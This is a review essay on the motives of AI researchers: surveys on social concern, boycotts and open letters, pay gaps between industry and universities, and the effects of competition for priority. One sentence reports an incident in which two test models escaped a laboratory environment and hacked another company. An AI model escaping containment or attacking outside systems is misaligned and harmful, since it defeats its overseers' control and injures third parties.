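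Some researchers adapt by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Williams reports that only 21.2 percent of the work in the research track of the software engineering conference relied solely on commercial models, and that researchers made greater use of open-weight ones. Open-weight models make it easier to repeat an experiment, and interpretability researchers need the parameters to look inside a model. But academics who use these models often depend on companies to release them. Williams also questions whether research based on them matches what software companies do. For example, a method for finding bugs may work well with a small open model but add nothing to the commercial model that a company's programmers already use.

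## The view that researchers work for the good of society

One view is that many researchers want AI to benefit society, and that this affects what they study and what they refuse to study. Academics who can't train the largest models often turn to medicine or to testing other people's systems, but some would do this even with unlimited computing power because they think the work helps people.

The best evidence that researchers work for the good of society comes from those who gave something up. Almost anyone can claim to want to help, since the claim sounds good and requires no sacrifice.

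### Refusing military work

In 2020 Joseph Redmon, who had created a popular program for finding objects in images while at the University of Washington, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. He said he had loved the work, and other researchers cited his papers very often, so either curiosity or the wish for credit alone would have kept him in the field.

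Other researchers have acted together. In 2018 KAIST, a South Korean university, opened a laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems, and more than 50 AI researchers in other countries announced they would stop working with KAIST. They called off the boycott after its president said the university did not intend to develop autonomous weapons. The same year, over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. Google later decided not to renew the contract.

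In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers to find out how widely they shared the protesters' objections. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20 percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent work on military logistics. Most respondents therefore seem to have objected to particular uses of AI more than to any work for the armed forces. Still, those who worked in the United States had little trust in the US military, rating it 0.73 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

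Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Of these opponents, 75 percent said they would avoid working on the weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 percent of all respondents, and 25 percent of all respondents said they would speak out publicly.

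Respondents were stating intentions that most of them had probably never had to act on. They were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, where a professor who doubts that her department will ever build weapons can say she would resign without expecting to lose her job.

Respondents were also willing to accept some limits on their own work. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 49 percent in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. Zhang and colleagues' broad definition included making systems more robust and better at doing what their operators intended, so a researcher could support safety either to protect the public or to make her programs work.

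### Public letters

Researchers have also tried to influence AI through public letters. In 2023 professors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined a call for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the laboratories did not stop. The following year, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks. Six withheld their names, presumably because they thought being identified could hurt them.

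The largest recent letter came from company employees, not academics. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, lists 1,171 signatories, whom it describes as employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,200. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, although some news reports implied that they did.

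Most people probably gave up little by signing this letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Hadas Gold of CNN reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, so an engineer at either company who signed was agreeing with her employer.

The letter's signatories also say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so an engineer could sincerely want a slower pace and still spend her days speeding up AI research. Academics face a milder version of this problem, because a student who delays a paper to check how people might misuse it could lose credit to a rival.

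### What researchers told University College London

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers with recent AI papers on arXiv, and analysed 4,260 responses. Seventy-seven percent of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or government. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, followed in March 2026.

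O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

| Opinion | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The figure of 87 percent includes the 33 percent of researchers who thought AI's benefits and risks were about equal. Only 54 percent saw more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The benefits researchers chose most often from a list were better access to education (75 percent) and easier jobs (72 percent). They also wanted governments to spend more on AI for healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

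Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since people who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility to its users. Among academics, 47 percent said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, a rule that would make training large models harder.

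A majority also thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Some academics may therefore already want to work on subjects other than those that companies fund or make popular. But the question didn't cover which subjects they would prefer, or whether they would change their own research if they could.

The survey included an open question about respondents' biggest worry about AI. A member of the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and job loss (7 percent). Only 3 percent named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

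Some of the 97 percent who didn't name existential risk may still have taken it seriously. Someone who thought extinction possible but fraud much more likely could have named fraud, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate how probable a catastrophe is. The result also depends on how the team categorized the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team counted these answers separately, as another 4 percent.

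Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed. The survey didn't define the term. People who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Five percent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think it inevitable.

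Believing that a dangerous system is inevitable can weaken a researcher's case for refusing to work on it. If other people will build it anyway, a researcher who leaves the field sacrifices her career without stopping them. The same belief could also give her a reason to stay and make the system safer, so it doesn't determine which project she should choose.

The survey has several weaknesses. The 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started it, but the 4,260 responses analysed came from only 4.3 percent of the people invited. Those who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to answer, which would exaggerate researchers' sense of responsibility. The questions were only in English. The sample also included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other fields, so it doesn't represent machine learning researchers alone. Opinions may also have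 changed since 2024, especially after incidents such as the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its test models escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports more pessimistic views from a small 2025 survey of academics and industry professionals. Of the 76 respondents in the analysis, 46 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 51 percent expected its long-term effect to be negative. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so their results can't show that researchers in general had become more pessimistic.

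Loakman and Lin's survey shows that some people work on AI while believing it does harm. They suggest that such people may stay in order to steer AI towards better uses. Interest or a good salary could also keep them there. Similarly, a researcher in the UCL survey who thought AI was beneficial may have chosen her topic for another reason, and found it pleasant to believe that the work was also useful.

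### What influential papers leave out

If researchers chose projects for the good of society, we might expect their papers to say who would benefit. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) looked for such statements in 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It is the full study behind the list of values in Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity*, though it groups the values a little differently.

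Six people read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, a total of more than 3,500 sentences. For each sentence, they noted any quality the paper presented as desirable in research. For example, a claim that a method trains faster than its rivals would count towards efficiency. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, worked through ten papers together, and added new values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society, and whether it discussed possible harm.

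The most common values were performance (in 96 percent of papers), generalisation to new data (89 percent), building on past work (88 percent), quantitative evidence (85 percent), efficiency (84 percent) and novelty (77 percent). No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

Sixty-eight of the 100 papers didn't mention any need in society. Another 17 named one without explaining how the research would help to meet it, 11 gave some explanation, and only four explained it rigorously. Ninety-eight didn't mention possible harm, one only mentioned it, and one discussed it.

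Two people independently annotated each of 40 papers to check how consistently readers would label the sentences. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for possible harm. The finding that almost nobody discussed harm is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of the values.

Authors can reply that their papers don't necessarily show why they did the research. Birhane and colleagues themselves note that authors typically write conference papers to win reviewers' approval. The games papers Cook read never mentioned personal interest, and authors can likewise leave out a wish to help society.

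The choice of papers also matters. A general method for training neural networks may have thousands of uses, so its authors would have little reason to single one out. Papers on such methods are also likely to be the most cited at a general conference, while someone who builds a tool for radiologists may publish it in a medical journal. All 100 papers appeared before NeurIPS began to require impact statements in 2020.

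This reply defends researchers' motives, but it implies that the wish to do good has less influence on their work. Suppose a student chooses medical imaging because she wants to help patients. If she thinks reviewers care mostly about performance, she may spend the last month before a deadline testing her program on another benchmark instead of finding out whether a hospital could use it. Reviewers' preferences would then have decided much of what she did with her topic.

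When researchers apply for grants, they may instead have a reason to exaggerate social benefits. One postdoc interviewed for a study of unintended consequences said that applicants usually describe their work's impact positively to win funding. A researcher could therefore promise to help thousands of patients in a grant proposal but not mention patients in the conference paper about the same project.

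### Why researchers seldom look for possible harm

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. The interviewers chose them because their research could lead to systems that the public uses. Nine of the 20 worked mainly on AI.

All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own work. But none routinely looked for them in advance. They mostly thought about consequences when a grant application or conference form required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

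Do and colleagues found several reasons for this:

- The researchers had no method for anticipating consequences. One new professor felt a responsibility to do it but also felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".
- They were in a hurry to publish. A professor who studies how people interact with computers said that AI researchers could start a project and have a written paper within three months.
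- Some relied on their university's ethics board. In the United States these boards protect people who take part in studies, and federal rules don't allow them to review a project's wider effects on society. Many AI projects have no human participants, so the boards may not look at them at all.
- Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. A professor who works on language said that her research aimed to reduce an existing problem, so it made little sense to worry about negative consequences.
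- Many thought their work was too far from a finished product to do much damage, or that policymakers and other people should deal with the consequences.

Students and supervisors in a research group could also go ahead with a project while each relied on the other to take responsibility. Several students assumed that their supervisors would notice any problems, since they had more experience. Several professors thought ethics courses had prepared their students well.

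The interviews also contain some of the best evidence that academics act on concern for the public. Three participants dropped a project or an idea after becoming aware of possible harm. One changed her research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of her work. Another said his supervisor had turned down an idea early in his doctorate because it could have harmful uses. Others fixed their systems or published warnings.

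In these cases, concern for society mainly led researchers to stop or repair something once they could see the harm, and seldom to look for harm when they were choosing a project. Some participants may also have decided against projects for ethical reasons and not thought to mention them. With only 20 participants, the study can explain why good intentions sometimes have little effect, but it can't show how often that happens in machine learning.

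Researchers can also struggle to warn others after publishing. Two participants discovered a problem only after their papers had come out, and found that they couldn't amend the papers without retracting them or adding a substantial new contribution.

### The division of moral labour

In their survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL saw some evidence of what they call a division of moral labour, in which researchers answer for the research itself and the rest of society answers for what people do with the results. Nearly a quarter of the answers about respondents' greatest worry concerned how people might use AI, whether maliciously, carelessly or too much. The team also found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that they were more willing to let the public help decide how to use AI than what to develop.

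Suppose a university group publishes a method for following a person across footage from several cameras. A company turns it into a product, which a police force buys and uses to track protesters. The researchers can blame the police, who chose whom to follow. The police can say the product was legal, and the company can say it doesn't control its customers. Each controls one step and can point to someone else who could have prevented the harm.

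There is a reasonable case for dividing responsibility this way. The researchers may know very little about policing, and the same method could help someone find a lost child or count animals in a forest. A legislature can ban tracking protesters and still allow the other uses, but the researchers could prevent it only by withholding the method from everyone. A language researcher in Do and colleagues' study said it was extremely difficult to predict what could go wrong before seeing a system in use.

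But some uses are easy to predict. Another participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA [the US National Security Agency] to spy on people". He had accepted this because, he said, "that is kind of why they were funding us". The funder's purpose was clear from the start, so uncertainty about the future was no excuse. The division also assumes that someone else will take responsibility for how the research is used. If lawmakers take five years to regulate a tool that a company can sell within months, nobody takes that responsibility in the meantime.

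Two thirds of researchers in the UCL survey wanted to hold creators responsible, which seems to conflict with this division, but they may not have been thinking of themselves. The question was about people who create AI systems, and an academic who publishes a method could reasonably take that to mean the company that builds a product with it. Many of the academics whom Do and colleagues interviewed saw their own work this way, although all of them had experience in industry. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and identified assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society as one of four main difficulties they faced in making sense of the technology.

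A researcher who accepts the division can choose a topic for its possible benefits and leave the harms to others. She will rarely have to refuse a topic, because almost any advance in machine learning could help someone. If she rejects the division and drops the camera project, another group may publish the same method a few months later and get the credit. Refusing is more likely to make a difference when many researchers do it together, as they did in the boycott of KAIST.

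## Do researchers' choices match the motives they state?

People with new AI doctorates say they choose jobs mainly for the research and the colleagues. Yet by 2020 about two thirds of them were joining companies, where researchers earn much more and publish much less. Some may have misjudged or misreported their motives, but they may also have found interesting work at companies or failed to find a university post.

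Researchers' choice of job is a better test of their motives than their choice of topic, because job offers come with salaries, so an observer can see how much pay a researcher gave up. Researchers motivated mainly by curiosity should accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own problems, and those who want credit should be wary of employers that won't let them publish. If money and computing power matter most, researchers should move to employers that start offering more of them. Those who put society first should turn down some well-paid jobs for more useful ones.

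### What AI graduates say they want

In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed people with AI doctorates from 20 leading US universities for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. They found email addresses for 2,325 people, most of whom had graduated between 2014 and 2018, and 254 completed the survey.

Between 64 and 70 percent of respondents rated each of four factors extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their research interests. About half gave that rating to salary, location and social impact, and fewer gave it to access to computing power and data. These answers fit the curiosity view best, although "growth" could mean learning more, getting promoted or eventually earning more.

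Respondents also chose up to five considerations that had mattered most in choosing their first job after the doctorate. Location, chosen by 63 percent, seemed to matter more than it did for an imagined future job, and social impact seemed to matter less. This comparison is rough because the two questions had different formats.

International graduates and US citizens gave salary about the same importance when they described an attractive job. But when they recalled their actual decision, 61 percent of the international graduates working in the United States picked salary, compared with 41 percent of the citizens.

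About 100 respondents rated a typical university job, and about 100 rated one at a large company. Universities scored higher on colleagues, technical challenges and research interests, while companies scored higher on salary and computing power. Averaged over all the factors, universities scored slightly higher.

That lead may be due to who answered. Fifty-four percent of respondents worked in universities, compared with 34 percent of similar graduates in an analysis of CVs cited by Aiken and colleagues. Respondents were also most willing to consider jobs in the sector where they already worked, so a more representative sample would probably have rated companies higher.

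### Putting a price on open science

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist to estimate how much salary scientists give up for the freedom to publish. If a biologist turns down $120,000 from a company that keeps its results secret and accepts $100,000 from one that lets her publish, she has given up $20,000 a year for that freedom. Comparing average salaries at the two kinds of employer could hide this difference, because better scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom.

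Comparing average salaries across scientists of different ability can hide how much each would give up to publish. In an invented example, an outstanding biologist has two offers of $100,000 from employers that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from an employer that doesn't. A weaker candidate has one offer of $60,000 with publishing and two of $72,000 without. Either biologist would have to give up a sixth of her best salary to publish, but publishing appears to cost almost nothing on average because the offers that allow it average about $86,700 and the others $88,000.

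Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre, 66 of whom had received more than one job offer, for a total of 164 offers. In her MIT course notes, *Scientific workforce*, the economist Heidi Williams (2015) reports that science-oriented employers, such as those that allowed publishing, offered about 20 percent less. (Stern's estimate was −0.19 in the logarithm of salary, or about 17 percent.) The discount disappeared when he ignored who had received each offer, but remained when he left out university jobs.

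In Stern's model, a scientist of ability γ earns

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

where S is 1 if the employer is science-oriented and 0 if not. β₀ is the value of ability to any employer, and βₛ is the extra value that a science-oriented employer gets from it. The scientist captures a share φ of that extra value, and αₛ measures how much she cares about open science. For example, suppose γ is 1, she values open science at $30,000, and it makes her worth $20,000 more to her employer. If she gets half of that gain, her salary will be $20,000 lower than at a secretive company. The discount can therefore understate how much scientists value open science.

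The discount also doesn't explain why they value it. A biologist may enjoy contributing to science, want recognition, or want publications that will get her a better-paid job later. Williams points out that Stern's study doesn't rule out the last motive. The pay cut could therefore fit three of the four views.

Later research makes the average discount look less informative. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept company jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The answers varied widely, and some seemed to see publishing as a burden. More capable scientists tended to want more money to give up publishing. A company that insists on secrecy could therefore avoid paying much extra by hiring scientists who don't mind secrecy, but it might miss some of the best candidates.

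Part of the pay gap between universities and companies also comes from differences in who works in each. According to *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, the gap shrinks from 28 to 13 percent after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics. An academic who looks at company salaries may therefore overestimate how much pay she is giving up.

### Who prefers industry

Survey averages can hide differences in what people want. Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 science and engineering doctoral students in *A taste for science?*. Those who preferred a research career in industry had a weaker "taste for science", which included the desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. They cared more about salary and resources, and were more interested in work closer to a finished product.

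Many people who join companies may be doing what they said they wanted. Students in a field could report a strong interest in free inquiry on average, while those who care least about it go into industry. But Roach and Sauermann used students' stated motives to predict their stated career preferences, so their results don't show which real job offers the students would have accepted.

Neither Stern nor Roach and Sauermann focused on machine learning, where the pay gap is unusually large and companies have published many papers. The closest AI counterpart to Stern's work is Nur Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*. Using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the US AI industry, he found that companies published more when they were trying to recruit, mainly in the fields where they were recruiting. This makes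 sense if AI researchers value publishing enough for companies to compete on it, but it doesn't show how much salary researchers would give up to publish.

### AI researchers who leave universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on AI careers. It links publication records to US Census Bureau data on the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry, defined here as anywhere outside higher education, rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

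The pay gap grew most among the highest earners. The table shows the annual earnings, in 2015 dollars, that a researcher needed to be in the top 1 percent of each group.

| Where they worked | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The pay gap between industry and universities was much smaller for most people. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages include some doctoral students, so the gap for professors may have been even smaller.

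The highest offers have since risen far above these figures. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered about $125 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. He turned it down, then accepted after Meta roughly doubled the offer. His case shows that money can change a decision, but few academics will ever get an offer that large.

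More academic AI researchers moved to industry as the pay gap grew. The share who moved each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. At a steady 3.4 percent a year, 29 percent of a group would leave within ten years, and at 6.6 percent about half would. But some of the younger researchers who left had just finished a doctorate and had no permanent university job to give up.

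Akcigit and colleagues estimated what researchers gained and lost by leaving for industry, comparing them with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63 percent more and published 64 percent fewer papers, relative to the comparison group. They produced about six times as many patents, from a low starting point. Across all sciences, the gain in earnings was only 23 percent.

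The researchers who left gave up a lot of papers, which suggests that academic credit wasn't their main aim. They may still have gained prestige, since one well-known model can impress other researchers more than several conference papers.

The figures also can't show whether the salary or the work attracted researchers. After Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, young researchers began moving more often to large, long-established companies. The annual rate of these moves rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while moves to other employers stayed flat. These companies had money, but they also had the data and processors for training large models, so researchers had reason to join them whether they wanted to be rich or were curious about such models.

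*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. The two groups probably had similar motives, but acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

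Having a paper accepted is unlikely to make researchers care more about money, so it presumably changed which jobs they could get. Some researchers seem to stay out of top companies only until one is interested in hiring them. But the effect is small, and most researchers with accepted papers didn't move because of the paper. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that men were more likely to go to top companies after publishing, while female students and postdocs were more likely to get tenure-track jobs. Women may have preferred universities, or companies may have recruited them less.

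### Too few university posts

A graduate who joins a company may have wanted a university job and not found one. CSET argued this in a report on why US computer science departments had too few teachers. In the departments it examined, the number of students tripled between 2011 and 2020, but the number of tenure-track professors rose by only 27 percent. Universities had tight budgets, and other departments were likely to resist cuts that would pay for more computer scientists.

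A shortage of university jobs could be mistaken for a growing preference for industry. According to the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to universities fell from 42.1 percent in 2010 to 23.7 percent in 2019, while the share who went to companies rose from 44.4 to 65.7 percent. The number entering universities stayed roughly level. If universities hired the same number of people every year, a 78 percent increase in graduates would produce that fall even if nobody's preferences changed.

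CSET's strongest evidence that graduates still want academic jobs is that departments went on filling about 70 to 80 percent of their tenure-track vacancies within a year, even after companies began investing heavily in AI around 2012. In a 2020 survey of 398 doctoral students specialising in AI, 71 percent were interested in an academic research career, although 90 percent were interested in industry research.

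Professors didn't seem to be leaving for companies in unusual numbers either. Between 2003 and 2020, 11 to 18 percent of the faculty who left each year went to industry, and retirement and moves to other universities were more common. This is compatible with the rising exit rate that Akcigit and colleagues found, because they also counted students and other junior researchers. The number of professors leaving for industry could also have risen while industry's share of departures stayed the same.

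Vacancy figures are imperfect evidence of what graduates want, though. CSET acknowledges that departments can fill posts by hiring each other's professors, which adds nobody to the field. A department might also count a search as successful even if its first four choices took jobs at Google instead.

Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a study in which Roach and Sauermann followed 854 science and engineering PhD students at 39 US universities. Eighty percent began the doctorate interested in an academic career, but a third of these had lost interest entirely by the time they neared graduation. Roach and Sauermann did not attribute this to a lack of jobs. The study was not specific to AI, but it makes it less likely that a shortage of academic posts explains the whole shift to companies.

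A better test would apply Stern's method to AI graduates who had offers from both a university and a company. If most chose the company, they probably preferred it, but if most chose the university, CSET's explanation would look much stronger.

### From jobs to topics

A researcher's job limits her choice of topic, especially if a company provides her funding or processors, but it still leaves her some choice. She could take a university post for the freedom and then spend years on topics that reviewers favor. There is less evidence on whether researchers' topics match their stated motives, and Xiang and colleagues left that question open in their 2025 review.

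To test this, someone could ask doctoral students to rank several possible projects and explain the ranking, then find out a year later which project each had done. They could also ask who made the decision, because a student may have given up her first choice at her supervisor's request.

Researchers may also act against their own views because they misjudge what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of such misjudgements from the NLP Community Metasurvey, in which 480 people in natural language processing gave their opinions on disputed questions and guessed how others would answer.

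Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and in scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data. Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47 percent would. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued the study of linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines.

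Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep a norm going even when few people believe in it. A student may doubt that a small benchmark gain means anything but include one in her paper because she thinks reviewers want it. When she later reviews papers, she sees benchmark gains in nearly all of them and concludes that the field cares about them. She then asks for one when a paper lacks it, and that paper's author also comes to think that reviewers want benchmark gains.

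The metasurvey measured opinions, not behavior, so it can't show how often this happens. Its respondents were volunteers, so their guesses about other researchers' opinions may have matched the whole field better than they matched the survey's results. They also answered before the release of ChatGPT, which probably changed many minds about scaling. A student who learns that most colleagues share her doubts may still need the benchmark gain if her reviewers don't know how common those doubts are.

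If pluralistic ignorance is common, meaning that many researchers follow a norm they privately reject because they think their colleagues accept it, then researchers can be sincere about their motives and still choose projects that don't fit those motives. Such a norm would also be easier to change than one most people believe in, because telling researchers what their colleagues think might be enough to weaken it.

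### Which view the careers support

Studies of researchers' careers moderately support the view that money and computing power matter most, at least in deciding where researchers work. Moves to industry became more common as companies gained an advantage in both, and some people moved to top companies after an accepted paper made them easier to recruit. But the same companies also gained interesting problems to work on, and universities created few new posts, which could also help explain the moves. The support is weaker still for choice of topic, because none of these studies followed how a researcher picked a project.

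Curiosity better explains why some people stay at universities. Many professors could earn more elsewhere, and in Stern's study, employers that let biologists do open science offered them lower salaries. But professors may also value tenure. Akcigit and colleagues also found that AI academics were getting a growing share of their income from second jobs, so staying at a university doesn't always mean giving up company money.

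The evidence on credit is mixed. Researchers who join companies publish much less, which suggests that papers were not what they wanted most, but accepted papers helped some of them get those jobs. A student may therefore compete hard for credit because it can help her get a job later.

Of the stated motives, concern for society has the least support, since graduates gave it less weight in the jobs they had taken than in the jobs they imagined. However, many people with this motive would be hard to identify from employment records, because someone who left a university to make a company's models safer would look the same as someone who left for a higher salary.

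## Does competition for papers and citations improve the research?

Competition for credit could make researchers work harder and check each other's results, or it could make them publish too soon. Kitcher, who wrote about prize-seeking chemists, and Donoho, who wrote about public leaderboards, both defended competition. Defenders would expect a method that wins a contest to keep winning on new data, and rivals to correct careless work quickly. Critics would expect researchers to do their worst work on the most contested problems, where they have the most to lose by being slow, and many published gains to disappear when someone checks them.

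The most careful measurements of racing come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams often work on the same protein, and there is only one right answer.

### What it costs to lose a race

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures what happens to a team when a rival publishes first. It uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

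The losers did better than the priority rule suggests. Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers, so they got 44 percent of the combined total. Most of the gap came from where the papers were published. Losing papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and within the same journal the difference in citations was only 4 percent. The later work of beginners who lost received 34 percent fewer citations than that of beginners who won. For experienced scientists, the difference was 16 percent.

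These estimates assume that the winners weren't better scientists. Hill and Stein found that a team's record and university were poor predictors of who would win, so the assumption is reasonable.

The races also test the Matthew effect, because teams of different standing made the same discovery at nearly the same time. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the two papers' citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

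Structural biologists greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped. In a survey, 822 of them guessed, on average, that a team had a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The actual chance was 3 percent, according to the archive's records. Respondents also expected scooped teams to receive 59 percent fewer citations. Researchers may therefore hurry more out of fear than because of the actual consequences of losing a race.

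### Do researchers rush the most important projects?

In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this fear lowers the quality of the work. To estimate how important each protein would have looked at the start of a project, they predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the prediction on facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The archive also holds objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can reveal.

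They then compared proteins near the top of the predicted range (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Teams working on the more important proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, finished about two and a half months sooner, and produced structures whose quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of each protein, in case important proteins are harder to study, but this reduced the difference in quality by only a tenth. They also found lower quality on the more important projects when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless people crowding into important topics can't be the main explanation.

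Hill and Stein's best check used structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to race. The quality of their work was also lower for more important proteins, but it fell less steeply than other scientists' did. Hill and Stein subtract the smaller decline from the larger one and attribute the remaining 0.4 standard deviations to competition. This works only if important proteins are harder by the same amount for both kinds of group.

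Hill and Stein also ran an experiment within a survey. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group scored only 3.4 percent lower on a list of quality checks they would carry out, such as repeating key experiments. These answers suggest that competition speeds up research a lot and lowers its quality only a little. But people may be reluctant to admit to skipping checks, and the archive data suggest a larger loss of quality.

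Later teams made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment, at an estimated cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein roughly estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. They don't conclude that science has too much competition, because they didn't measure its benefits, such as extra effort.

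### From proteins to machine learning

Hill and Stein repeated the survey experiment in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 responses. The prospect of a rival shortened the expected time in every field and reduced quality checks in most, but none of these fields was computer science.

They give three conditions for the pattern to appear elsewhere. Researchers must agree about which projects are promising, or they won't pursue the same ones. They must be worse off if they lose. Extra time must also improve the work, which may not happen if good results come from sudden insight.

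Machine learning meets the first condition when many groups are trying to improve the same kind of model on the same benchmark, but not when someone opens a new line of research. It meets the second more weakly than structural biology does. Conferences disregard similar work that appeared shortly before the deadline, and a student often learns about a rival from a preprint while she can still change her project. In structural biology, 80 percent of the scientists Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it.

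The third condition probably holds for most experimental papers in machine learning. With another month, a student could make her result more reliable by repeating her experiment from different random starting points, or by tuning the older method as carefully as her own.

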